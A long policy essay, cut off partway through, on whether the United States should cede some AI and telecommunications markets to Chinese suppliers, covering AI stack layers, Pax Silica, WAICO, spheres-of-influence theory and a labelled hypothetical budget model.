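# Dividing the World Between American and Chinese AI: Proposals for Tacit Spheres of Technological Influence

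## AI stacks, spheres of influence and the two coalitions

The United States and China are the two leading producers of artificial intelligence (AI), and most other countries depend on one or both of them for the chips, networks and software that AI requires. The US government treats these markets as part of its rivalry with Beijing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the full range of American AI technology to partners. The policy question is whether Washington must compete to supply every country's AI and telecommunications, or can leave some countries to Chinese suppliers.

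The United States could cede some AI markets to China by treaty. It could also do so tacitly, by no longer contesting them and expecting Beijing to show similar restraint elsewhere. Few authors have proposed this tacit approach for AI under the name of spheres of influence. Much of the reasoning comes from older writing on grand strategy, which dealt with armies, borders and buffer states, and it is unclear how much of that reasoning applies to chips and software.

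### The AI stack

An "AI stack" is the set of layers needed to run AI: energy and data centres, chips, networks and cloud, models, and applications. American and Chinese companies compete at every layer, though not with equal strength.

Energy and data centres come first. A data centre is a hall of servers with a large and steady supply of electricity. Leading operators include the American company Equinix and the Chinese company GDS. In 2026, the consultancy BCG put data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at more than 50 gigawatts in the United States, 31 in China and 12 in the European Union. Those totals cover all kinds of computing. For AI computing alone, BCG cites an estimate that the American stock is eight times the size of China's.

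The specialised chips inside the data centres do the arithmetic. Nvidia is the leading chip company on the American side, and Huawei, with its Ascend series, leads on the Chinese side. Huawei competes partly by linking very large numbers of chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD combines as many as 8,192 Ascend processors into a single system, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Each company's chips have their own programming software, CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei. BCG notes that developers would have to rewrite most working AI code to move it from one to the other.

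Networks carry the data, and cloud companies rent out computing power over them. Amazon Web Services is the largest American cloud provider and Alibaba Cloud the largest Chinese one. Huawei is the world's biggest maker of network equipment. The American company Cisco leads in routers, but no American company matches Huawei's range of mobile base stations. The main alternatives come from Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, so when Washington competes with China over a mobile network, it is usually promoting a European product.

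A model is the trained program that turns a request into an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known American models, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the leading Chinese developers. Applications are the products people open on a phone or computer, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance.

BCG counts only four layers and does not list energy or mobile networks separately. A count that includes both suits the policy question better, since governments were quarrelling over Huawei's mobile networks years before they quarrelled over AI models. BCG adds that data rules, export controls and procurement conditions apply across the whole stack and, together with technical differences, determine which layers a customer can combine. Some systems use both American and Chinese layers. DeepSeek trained its V4 model at least partly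 on chips that Nvidia designed, then released it in April 2026 in a form optimised to run on Huawei's chips.

### Open-weight and closed models

American and Chinese developers tend to release their models in different ways, which affects how much control a supplier keeps after the sale. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run only on servers that their developers control or license, and users reach them over a network. An open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are public, so anyone can download, change and run it. Munga (2026) explains in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that open weights are more common among Chinese developers and spare users any fee per use. Developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and source code, whereas a fully open-source project such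 as OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, also publishes the code and information about the data.

The division by nationality is a tendency and may not last. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and Nvidia publishes the weights of Nemotron 3.5. Chinese government agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

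Foreign customers of a closed American model can lose access to it if the US government orders the developer to cut them off. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released a new closed model, the government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. As a result, according to BCG, Anthropic had to suspend the model for all its customers. No government could do that to weights that users already hold on their own machines, although it could stop a developer from publishing the next version. A country that uses open weights still needs the lower layers of the stack. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, must still find the chips and the data centre to run it.

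### Spheres of influence

A sphere of influence is a region where one outside power limits the independence of weaker states and keeps rival powers out. Latham (2022) uses this definition in *Spheres of influence in a multipolar world*, a paper for the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, and adds a scale of intensity. At the lower end, the dominant power only excludes its rivals. At the upper end, it also shapes the weaker states' foreign policy and their domestic political and economic systems. Exclusion alone limits independence, because a state that cannot turn to a second patron has lost much of its bargaining power with the first.

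In *Spheres of Influence*, the sociologist Etzioni (2015) argues that the dominant power in a sphere has less control than an occupier or coloniser but more than the leader of a coalition. It works mainly through ideological appeal and economic means such as aid, credit, investment and access to markets. Where it relies on force, Etzioni considers "sphere of dominance" the better term. Cheap loans for a mobile network or subsidised access to a cloud would fit this account. An AI sphere need not form a single region, which is also consistent with the account. Most historical spheres lay next to the power that held them, but Etzioni points out that the Soviet Union included Cuba in its own.

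Spheres also differ in how far rival powers accept them. In a formal sphere, the powers write the boundaries down, as Britain and Russia did for Persia in 1907. In a tacit sphere, which Latham calls informal, rivals respect the boundaries in practice without a written agreement, as they did with the United States' sphere in the Western Hemisphere in the nineteenth century. An unrecognised sphere is a claim that other great powers reject. Latham's example is Russia's claim to a sphere that includes Ukraine.

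Latham and Etzioni differ somewhat on how well a tacit sphere keeps the peace. Latham lists recognition as one condition of a stable sphere, but considers informal recognition enough to meet it. Etzioni describes spheres in general as tacit agreements in which competing powers refrain from pulling countries out of each other's spheres, but argues that spheres reassure rivals most when the powers define them explicitly, because their limits are then less likely to be misunderstood. An unspoken division of AI markets would spare an American president the embarrassment of signing countries away, but would give up some of the clarity of an explicit one.

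Neither author was writing about AI, but the concept can be applied to technology. A technological sphere is a group of countries whose AI and telecommunications depend mainly on one power's suppliers. It can look just like a large market share, except that in a sphere other suppliers are shut out. If a country buys most of its equipment from Huawei because the price is good, and can buy from Nokia next year, Huawei merely has a large share of that market. China has a sphere there only if the alternative is closed off. Beijing might do this by attaching conditions to its loans, or Washington by ceasing to offer anything. Lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that a customer stays with one it would not choose afresh, can produce a similar result without either government intending it.

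A Ugandan case illustrates how a company can gain market share without shutting out its rivals. The developer of Sunflower, a language model for several local languages, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3. Nothing tied the developer to Alibaba, and it turned to Google's Gemma for newer work. Munga reports that Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run and could work on phones.

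The markets most closed to the rival power's AI suppliers today are the United States and China themselves. BCG found that companies can barely mix American and Chinese suppliers inside either country. Apple, for example, works with Alibaba on its AI features in China and with OpenAI everywhere else. Companies elsewhere can still combine the two at a manageable cost, but BCG expects political pressure to make that harder soon. That forecast deserves more caution than BCG's description of the present, because the firm makes its living by advising companies on such choices.

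### Pax Silica and WAICO

The United States and China have each founded a coalition around AI. The two are rather different kinds of organization, though press reports often treat them as the beginnings of two blocs.

Pax Silica is the US-led coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Seven countries signed its founding Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy. Some joined at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, but reports differ on how many. The State Department announced nine new parties, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), while MLex's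 *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) gives ten new countries, based on the department's own statement.

The coalition says it aims to secure the inputs AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and to reduce reliance on vulnerable supply chains. Jewish Insider describes the aim more bluntly as less global dependence on China. Signatories agree to pursue joint projects, invest together and protect sensitive technologies, according to a summary in Particle News' *US and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, which had 35 signatories by August 2026, is about wider access to AI and faster deployment. Its signatories commit to favouring growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's summary. Counts of "members" can therefore mislead, because a country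 may have signed the Statement but not the Declaration.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

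SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, has the most complete list of members. It names 37 countries: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. On 9 November 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman gave the latest official figure of 38 founding members, as reported by Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). Chatham House described all 29 original founders as countries of the Global South, the loose group of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The label fits most of them, but it hardly fits Russia, Belarus or Serbia.

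WAICO's stated purposes are to promote international cooperation on AI and its global governance, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: improving developing countries' AI skills and access to AI, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and supporting the United Nations in AI governance. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. China has also outlined about 5,000 training opportunities, which it would provide through cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union.

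Members' obligations in return are much less clear. SESEC's account of the agreement includes no duty to buy Chinese systems or reject American ones. Ratification has only begun. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first to do so. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the researcher Veronika Blablová noted that little was known about how the organisation worked or was funded, and thought it mostly brought together projects that China already ran with individual countries. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 took the organisation more seriously, arguing that bodies which train officials, convene governments and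 set technical standards gradually shape what counts as normal practice, whatever their founding texts contain.

Neither coalition is a sphere of influence in this sense. Pax Silica deals mostly with the lower layers of the stack and who produces them, while WAICO deals with who gets to use AI and under what rules. A country could consistently sell minerals to Pax Silica and take training from WAICO, and Kazakhstan has joined both. The push towards exclusion comes from the State Department, which has said that trusted partners in Pax Silica cannot also engage substantively in initiatives with a competing vision, according to Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026).

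### Three positions and five disputed questions

The first position is that the United States should accept, without saying so in a treaty, that Chinese systems will prevail in parts of the world, and should concentrate on the markets that matter most to it. The second is that it should compete in every market, because each country that comes to depend on Chinese AI strengthens Beijing. The third is that nobody should divide the world, and that countries should remain free to mix American, Chinese and other suppliers.

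Their advocates disagree about values, above all about how much the choices of smaller countries should count. They also disagree on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. What did earlier spheres of influence achieve, and who paid for it?
2. Which parts of the AI stack can two powers divide between them?
3. What do developing countries actually adopt?
4. Does the adoption of a power's technology bring that power political influence?
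5. Do two blocs make catastrophic AI risks harder or easier to manage together?

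## The case for accepting Chinese technology in some markets

The argument for letting Chinese systems prevail in some countries was first about American power in general and was only later applied to telecommunications and AI. Its advocates think Chinese technology can do harm, but they believe that the United States cannot keep it out of every country and that the result of trying would not justify the money spent and goodwill lost.

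### Spheres as a fact of world politics

In *The New Spheres of Influence*, the political scientist Graham Allison (2020) argued that spheres of influence persisted after the Cold War, but the United States had become strong enough to treat the whole world as its own. By 2020 that was no longer true, and Allison concluded that Americans would have to accept that other powers had spheres too.

Most of Allison's evidence is economic. The American share of world output fell from nearly half in 1950 to a quarter in 1991 and a seventh by 2020. China's economy grew from 20 per cent of the American one in 1991 to 120 per cent. The figures for China use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower Chinese prices, so they are a better guide to what Beijing can buy at home than to what it can finance abroad. Allison also compares the $1.3 trillion that China could invest in infrastructure under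 its Belt and Road Initiative with the $113 million that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced for new investments in the Indo-Pacific. Comparing a whole programme with a single announcement exaggerates the gap, but even a much fairer comparison would show a large one.

Allison describes strategy as matching means to ends, and says that one of the most common ways to fail is to pursue an end that the available means cannot reach. The article's main historical example is a dispute between two American diplomats in 1945. George Kennan proposed openly dividing Europe into spheres with the Soviet Union. Charles Bohlen replied that "foreign policy of that kind cannot be made in a democracy", but by 1947 he had accepted that there were two worlds and that Washington should bind the non-Soviet one together. Bohlen's first objection would apply to a treaty that assigned countries to China, but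 it would hardly apply to a decision by Washington not to bid on a tender.

Allison's article proposes that Washington rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement it left under President Trump, and combine it with a European one. That would put nearly 70 per cent of world output on one side and about 20 per cent on China's. The article does not recommend a general retreat, so anyone who cites it in favour of conceding AI markets should also accept its case for a much tighter coalition among the countries that remain.

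Allison notes that Chinese companies lead in many areas of applied AI, but connects technology with spheres in only one short passage, where he says that spheres extend beyond geography and gives the internet as an example. Because the United States led in building the internet, its intelligence agencies could listen to other countries on a scale that few people understood until Edward Snowden, a former contractor, disclosed it in 2013. Afterwards, many governments resisted the American campaign against Huawei's 5G mobile networks. According to Allison, one leader complained that Washington wanted other countries to reject equipment that would help China spy and to buy equipment that would help the United States spy.

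Latham is more specific about which spheres to accept. Defense Priorities, which published Latham's paper, belongs to the restraint school of American strategy, which favours fewer commitments abroad and rejects global primacy. The paper's main idea is "commitment asymmetry", meaning that a great power seeking a sphere near its own borders usually cares more about the outcome than the United States does, and will spend and risk more.

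Latham's "differentiated" strategy would still have Washington resist a sphere that shut the United States out of a key region's economy, tipped the balance of power in an important region, weakened America's own sphere or threatened its homeland. Resistance must also have some prospect of success, which depends on the regional balance of power, how much each side cares, and whether the local states are able and willing to resist. Latham thinks these conditions hold in most of the Western Pacific, so Washington need not accept China's claims there, though Taiwan and the South China Sea are the doubtful cases.

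Applied to AI, Latham's test would favour accepting Chinese technology in Tajikistan, which borders China, matters little to Washington and could hardly resist Beijing alone. It would not favour acceptance in Indonesia, which is large and able to refuse either power. Because the test concerns economic exclusion and not market share, Washington could tolerate Huawei as the biggest supplier almost anywhere, but should object if Huawei became the only supplier allowed across Southeast Asia.

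Commitment asymmetry is harder to apply to software and chips. Great powers care about their borders because hostile armies might cross them, but that reason doesn't apply to a market such as Kenya, which borders neither the United States nor China. There may be a commercial asymmetry instead. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy Rhodium Group, argues that China can create value beyond the model layer only if it can sell abroad. If so, Chinese companies would fight hard for foreign customers. But the report concludes, contrary to Latham, that because China depends on foreign markets, the United States and its partners should jointly close some of theirs to Chinese suppliers.

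Lyle Goldstein, who directs the Asia programme at Defense Priorities, endorses spheres more openly than Latham. Responsible Statecraft's *US-China symposium* asked 14 experts in 2026 where an American sphere in the Pacific should end and a Chinese one begin. Goldstein placed Taiwan in China's sphere and Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines in America's, and would yield to Beijing over disputed rocks and reefs. The scholars Lindsey O'Rourke and Joshua Shifrinson claim that such arrangements reduce conflict. Goldstein warns that Beijing dislikes the term "spheres of influence" and advises American officials to use another.

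The proposal does not mention technology, which is a serious omission because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design. Goldstein sees no vital American interest in Taiwan's future, but a boundary that suits both powers' navies could put at risk the supply of chips, the layer of the AI stack where the United States and its partners are strongest.

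### Huawei and the cost of outbidding China

Technology specialists reached a related view through the dispute over 5G. In November 2020 a bipartisan working group of just under thirty China scholars, scientists, business figures and former officials published *Meeting the China Challenge*, a report for the next administration. Peter Cowhey, a dean at the University of California San Diego, chaired the group. Its members included the former US trade representative Charlene Barshefsky, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from the 21st Century China Center, one of the two institutes that organised the group.

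In passages on Huawei that Asia Times quotes at length, the report calls totally excluding the company from world markets "not feasible". The group said a ban could work in some countries, especially allies. Elsewhere it preferred what it called a layered approach, which meant securing networks as far as possible and guarding against spying and sabotage in the applications and devices that connect to them. It reasoned that Chinese components and software would be spread among billions of connected devices whatever Washington did.

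The phrase "learn to live with Huawei" comes from the Asia Times columnist and goes further than the group did. Clark's *New U.S. Strategy Unveiled for a Smart Competition with China* reports that Cowhey called Huawei's lead real and said it posed real security issues. The group gave up on a worldwide ban but still favored competing in most other ways. It wanted to help new companies enter the 5G market and supported strict export controls on equipment for making advanced chips. Its judgment about the ban has held up. According to an account from Carnegie Mellon University, much of Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East adopted the Chinese equipment because it was cheap and good enough.

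In *To Re-Establish U.S. Influence, Biden Should Play Rope-a-Dope* (2021), the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon made the more general case against outbidding Beijing. The title refers to Muhammad Ali's tactic of leaning on the ropes while an opponent wore himself out with punches. They advised Washington not to contest many of China's and Russia's efforts to win client states, arguing that the rivals would pay for those clients and often gain little from them. Some Chinese loans had financed useful projects, but others had gone into "white elephants" and corruption, and had turned local opinion against Beijing.

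Cooley and Nexon's main example was a telecommunications agreement with Ecuador. The US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, had agreed to repay billions of dollars that Ecuador owed to China, and in return Ecuador promised to expel Chinese companies from its communications network. The debt dated from a 2008 deal in which China lent money against energy supplies. The agreement thus rescued the Chinese creditors as well as the Ecuadorean government, and Cooley and Nexon expected other governments to notice that the two powers would bid against each other.

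The Ecuador example shows that Washington can overpay for one promise, but not that cheaper bargains are unavailable elsewhere. Cooley and Nexon were also writing mainly about loans and construction, which are an imperfect guide to AI. A government that falls out with Beijing over a loan can keep the road that the loan paid for, but one that falls out with its cloud supplier may have to rebuild its systems and retrain its staff.

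### Four versions of the proposal

Under a **division by region**, each power would stay out of the other's neighbourhood. Goldstein favours this arrangement in matters of security. Allison accepts that regional spheres exist, and Latham would accept some and resist others. A regional division of AI would require Washington to stop promoting American systems in countries near China, and Beijing to stop promoting Chinese systems in another region, most obviously Latin America.

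Existing trade does not follow regional spheres of influence. Kazakhstan borders China, yet its government signed a deal in 2026 involving Nvidia for up to $10 billion of investment in a "data center valley". *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) reports the deal and adds that Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Leaving Kazakhstan to Beijing would mean giving up a willing American customer. The reverse problem arises in South America, where China is the largest trading partner of much of the continent, as Karthik Sankaran of the Quincy Institute, another think tank in the restraint school, observed in the symposium. Another participant, Paul Heer, suggested that the two powers' spheres could overlap, as they already do in trade and diplomacy. Overlapping spheres describe AI markets better, but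 if both powers' suppliers can sell freely in a country, neither power has a technological sphere there.

Cooley and Nexon argue for **quiet non-contestation**, in which Washington would decline to outbid China in countries that matter little to American security. This would not require dividing the world into regions or reaching an agreement with Beijing. American companies could still sell in those countries, but with little public finance or diplomatic pressure behind them. The approach is easy to reverse, but it obtains nothing from Beijing in return, whereas a regional division would involve some mutual restraint.

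For AI, Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) comes close to this view without adopting it. The think tank says that the United States lacks the public resources to compete with China everywhere and should not try to raise them. It recommends concentrating support on a handful of countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and accepting some Chinese presence even there. However, it thinks ceding major markets is probably wrong at this stage. This selective competition would leave many smaller markets with little American public money.

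A third possibility is **conceding some layers of the stack while guarding others**. The Asia Times columnist offered a version of this in 2020. Huawei and Ericsson earn single-digit returns on equity from network equipment, and the larger profits lie in what companies build on top of the networks. The columnist argued that if Washington would not create its own equipment champion, it should let Americans buy cheap Chinese equipment, subject to security review, and put its effort into applications. The columnist did not want the United States to cede 5G, but offered this as the best course if it did. The working group stopped well short of this and would have given Huawei no part in building America's own 5G networks.

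Carnegie also favours the cloud and model layers over others, but it would not leave networks to China in every case. It would require local companies that receive large quantities of American AI chips to remove Chinese networking equipment. In effect, it would use the strong American position in chips to limit Huawei in sensitive places.

Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium rate eight layers of the AI stack, comparing China with a group they call the G7+, which includes the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They find China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy. The G7+ dominates semiconductors, cloud and applications, and has a slight edge in networks. The two sides are at parity in models. Goujon and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as a list of what Washington could concede. China's control of magnets, batteries and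 raw materials would let it disrupt American production of robots and other AI devices, so conceding the lower layers might also weaken the United States in the higher ones.

The last version is **planning for loss without conceding**. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, offers a forecast that could support such planning. It predicts an "asymmetric" division in which American companies keep the lead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. At the start of 2026, American companies controlled about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. The essay calls for the United States to adapt to a long competition and work with China on shared risks, but it does not call for Washington to leave any market.

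American agencies and companies would work to make Chinese success less damaging and easier to reverse. They could promote standard interfaces between models and applications, so that a customer in Jakarta could replace a Chinese model with an American one without rewriting its software. Where a Chinese model is better than any American one, an application could use it but have a weaker, trusted model check the answers, though this would be slower and more expensive. Rules could allow hospitals to send limited, anonymised data to a Chinese diagnostic system, which a blanket ban would prevent.

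Such measures would also make it safer not to contest a market, because one left to China today would be easier to win back. They would help less with data centres and mobile networks, which no standard interface can replace.

### What the case assumes

A strategist might reject one version of this case and accept another, but all of them share some premises. The first is that the two powers will have less friction if they compete less over third countries. Latham lists ways accepted spheres could help: they could set clear red lines, create buffer zones that ease fears of encirclement, keep commitments in line with American capabilities, and give client states fewer chances to draw their patrons into conflicts.

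Buffer zones have no obvious counterpart in AI, since a Huawei cloud in Kenya doesn't move an army closer to anyone's border. The argument that accepting Chinese technology in some markets would reduce disputes is stronger, though the benefit would be modest. Washington now presses other countries to remove Chinese equipment, and Goujon and colleagues expect Beijing to respond to tighter American controls by using its control over critical inputs. Dropping the demand in countries of little importance would remove one cause of dispute. But the chip controls would continue to cause others, and some restrainers reject spheres of influence as a basis for peace.

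Advocates also believe that warnings lose force when American officials make them everywhere. A government may listen to advice about one military base's network but stop listening if Washington also objects to Chinese equipment in every school and clinic. According to the account from Carnegie Mellon University, the 5G campaign faltered because the alternatives cost more, the warnings often came after the equipment was in place, and American diplomats sounded like salespeople. The diplomats also seemed to turn an ordinary purchase into a choice between blocs.

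Only the last of those reasons directly supports the premise. A narrower campaign might also have failed if the Chinese equipment was still cheaper and already installed. The Carnegie Endowment cites estimates that Chinese digital products can cost 30 to 40 per cent less than foreign competitors' and reports that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia charge 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. It advises Washington to make a real offer and narrow its demands. Washington would ask for secure data centres, help in enforcing export controls and limits on Huawei in the public sector, but would not insist that a country cut its economic ties with China. This is good advice for a government that means to compete, and it supports leaving a market only where Washington has no offer to make.

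Another argument is that the stakes in many markets are low. Cooley and Nexon say that most gaps in the American alliance network exist because the countries concerned do not matter to US security. They cite Tajikistan, Sudan and Madagascar as countries that Washington had considered too unimportant for much spending, and deny that Chinese patronage suddenly makes such places important. In the Lawyers, Guns & Money post *Avoiding an Expensive and Counter-Productive “Great-Power Competition” Trap*, Nexon connects this argument to "learning that it's okay to lose" and to taking a medium-term view of rivalry. He admits that American elections make such patience difficult.

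This argument is more convincing for Madagascar than for Nigeria. Nigeria will probably be the world's third most populous country by 2050, and Carnegie counted more than 19,000 technology start-ups there in 2025. No large American cloud company had built a full-scale data centre in the country by then, although Amazon had opened a smaller facility in Lagos. A rule based on present importance could lead Washington to neglect a market just before it became valuable. Waiting would do little harm if dissatisfied customers could switch suppliers later, but Carnegie expects early suppliers of cloud infrastructure to be hard to displace.

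Larger countries tend to keep ties with both powers so as not to depend on either. Carnegie warns that if Washington refuses to share a market with Chinese companies, it may have to settle for smaller partners such as Costa Rica and Uruguay. Washington could therefore lose the important markets by demanding exclusivity. It may need to tolerate Huawei in part of Indonesia's stack to sell American cloud services in the rest.

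The remaining premise is that American export finance is limited. In 2024 the US Export-Import Bank (EXIM), which finances purchases of American exports, authorised $8.4 billion across all sectors, according to Carnegie. Its programme for competing with China covers ten sectors. Between 2020 and 2023 the programme directed 88 per cent of its support to renewable energy and wireless communications, leaving less than 12 per cent for the other eight, including AI.

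American technology companies have far more to invest. *The Myth of the AI Race* puts their plans for chips, data centres and energy in the trillions of dollars. But companies build where they expect a return, and may pass over poorer countries unless a government lender takes some of the risk. Private investment may therefore not make up for the scarcity of public money in the markets where Washington would have to decide whether to compete with China.

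### An illustration with a $10 billion budget

The following numbers are invented. Suppose Washington has $10 billion of export finance for AI and needs $1.5 billion per market to displace a Chinese rival. The budget is slightly more than EXIM's total for 2024. The cost per market is a guess, though the agreement with Ecuador involved billions of dollars.

If Washington divides the money equally among twenty markets, each receives $0.5 billion, a third of the $1.5 billion needed to win it, and the United States wins none. If Washington chooses five markets, each receives $2 billion and the United States wins all five. It could also win six, at $1.67 billion each, but adding a seventh would reduce each share to $1.43 billion and lose them all. Winning all twenty would take $30 billion.

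The result depends partly on the example's assumption that $1.4 billion achieves nothing and $1.5 billion wins the whole market. Real markets are rarely like that, and half the money might still pay for a data centre that serves half the customers. If gains rose in proportion to spending, it would not matter how Washington divided the budget. If the first few hundred million dollars achieved the most, Washington would do better to spread the money widely. The example also assumes a fixed price, although Beijing might respond to an American offer by improving its own.

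A more important assumption is that markets do not affect one another, so China's gains in the fifteen abandoned markets make no difference in the five that Washington contests. In practice, those gains might matter, because companies that sell in more countries can often spread their costs and charge less. Suppose each market left to China adds $50 million to the cost of displacing Chinese suppliers in every other market.

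| Markets contested | Finance for each | Won if markets are independent | Won if each conceded market adds $50 million to the cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.50 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | $1.43 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | $1.67 billion | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | $2.00 billion | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | $2.50 billion | 4 | 4 |

The plan for five markets now fails because conceding fifteen adds $750 million to the cost of each remaining market, bringing it to $2.25 billion when only $2 billion is available. The United States loses all five if each concession adds more than about $33 million. If it competes for only four, it can still win them at $2.3 billion each.

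Spreading $10 billion over twenty markets fails whether or not the markets are linked, but links strengthen the argument for a larger budget or for sharing the cost with allies. With the same $50 million effect, winning fifteen markets would cost $26.25 billion and winning all twenty would cost $30 billion. The last five would therefore add only $3.75 billion, half of what five markets would cost if they were not linked.

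## The case for contesting every market

Current American policy rests largely on the belief that losing one market makes the next harder to win. If so, the United States has a reason to compete even in countries that matter little to it. The AI Action Plan offers the full American stack, from chips to applications and standards, "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It warns that countries that cannot get American AI will turn to America's rivals. The offer covers every region, but only countries willing to join qualify, and much of the later debate has been about what they must give up to do so.

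Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has described the aim as market share, with as much of the world's AI use as possible running on American models and hardware. This goal is easier to measure than "winning the race", but it doesn't quite justify contesting every market. A government that wanted to maximise use of American AI would spend its money where each dollar gained the most users, which would usually mean Indonesia before Tajikistan. To justify competing in Tajikistan as well, advocates of contesting every market need to show that Chinese success there would hurt American companies elsewhere.

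The policy extends even to China. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, defended approving some Nvidia chip sales to Chinese customers as part of spreading American technology worldwide, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. Such sales can keep Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. But the same chips can train Chinese models that compete with American ones in Jakarta and Nairobi, so a sale that helps the United States in chips may hurt it in models.

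### Why losing one market might weaken others

The first reason is that conceding some markets could raise the cost of competing in others, as the earlier illustration assumed. Developing a model costs about the same whether ten million people use it or a hundred million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese company spends $1 billion a year on development and $10 a year on computing for each customer. With 50 million customers, it must charge each one $30 a year to break even. If it gains another 50 million in markets that Washington has left alone, its break-even price falls to $20. An American rival would then need an extra $50 million a year to match that $10 cut in a contested market of 5 million customers.

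But the effect shrinks as the company grows. If it already has 500 million customers in China, development costs only $2 per customer, and another 50 million would lower this to about $1.82. Matching that reduction in the same contested market would cost less than $1 million a year. Leading Chinese developers have a very large home market, so the argument from scale is weak for any one small country, but stronger for a large country or for dozens of small ones together. It would also be stronger if Rhodium Group is right that Chinese companies can create value beyond the model layer only by selling abroad.

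Developers' habits may also link markets. Engineers tend to build on tools they already know, and what they build attracts more users to those tools. Nvidia benefits from this more than any other company, because so much code depends on its CUDA software. If a country's universities and start-ups learn on Huawei's chips instead, they will write programs that engineers in other countries can also run on Huawei's chips.

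Chinese AI models have a larger following than American ones. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* cites figures from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. Developers had made more than 300,000 new models from Qwen. Downloads exaggerate use, since one automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real preference.

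That preference extends beyond countries where Washington has failed to compete. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to the commerce secretary about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). Chinese developers can evidently win users through free downloads even in the United States, and competing harder for Madagascar would do little to stop them. This preference may also be weak. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower switched from Qwen to Gemma once Gemma suited it better. Familiarity probably ties customers to chips much more firmly than to open-weight models.

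The last link is technical standards, which tend to follow the equipment already in use. Buyers want new equipment to work with the old, so other suppliers have to copy the most common supplier's interfaces. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, has said that the next generation of global AI infrastructure should rest on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes exports.

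Standards do not always protect the company that sets them. Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia all build to the same international 5G standards, so Huawei's large sales did not leave its competitors with incompatible equipment. DeepSeek accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so programmers can easily replace an OpenAI model with a DeepSeek one. A widely used American standard may thus make it easier to leave an American supplier. A conceded market would weaken others through standards only if the dominant supplier's interfaces were both popular and closed.

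### The lesson of 5G

Advocates of contesting every market see the matter as urgent largely because of the dispute over Huawei's mobile networks. In their view, the United States warned other governments too late and had no American product to offer, so governments that took the warnings seriously had to pay to remove working equipment.

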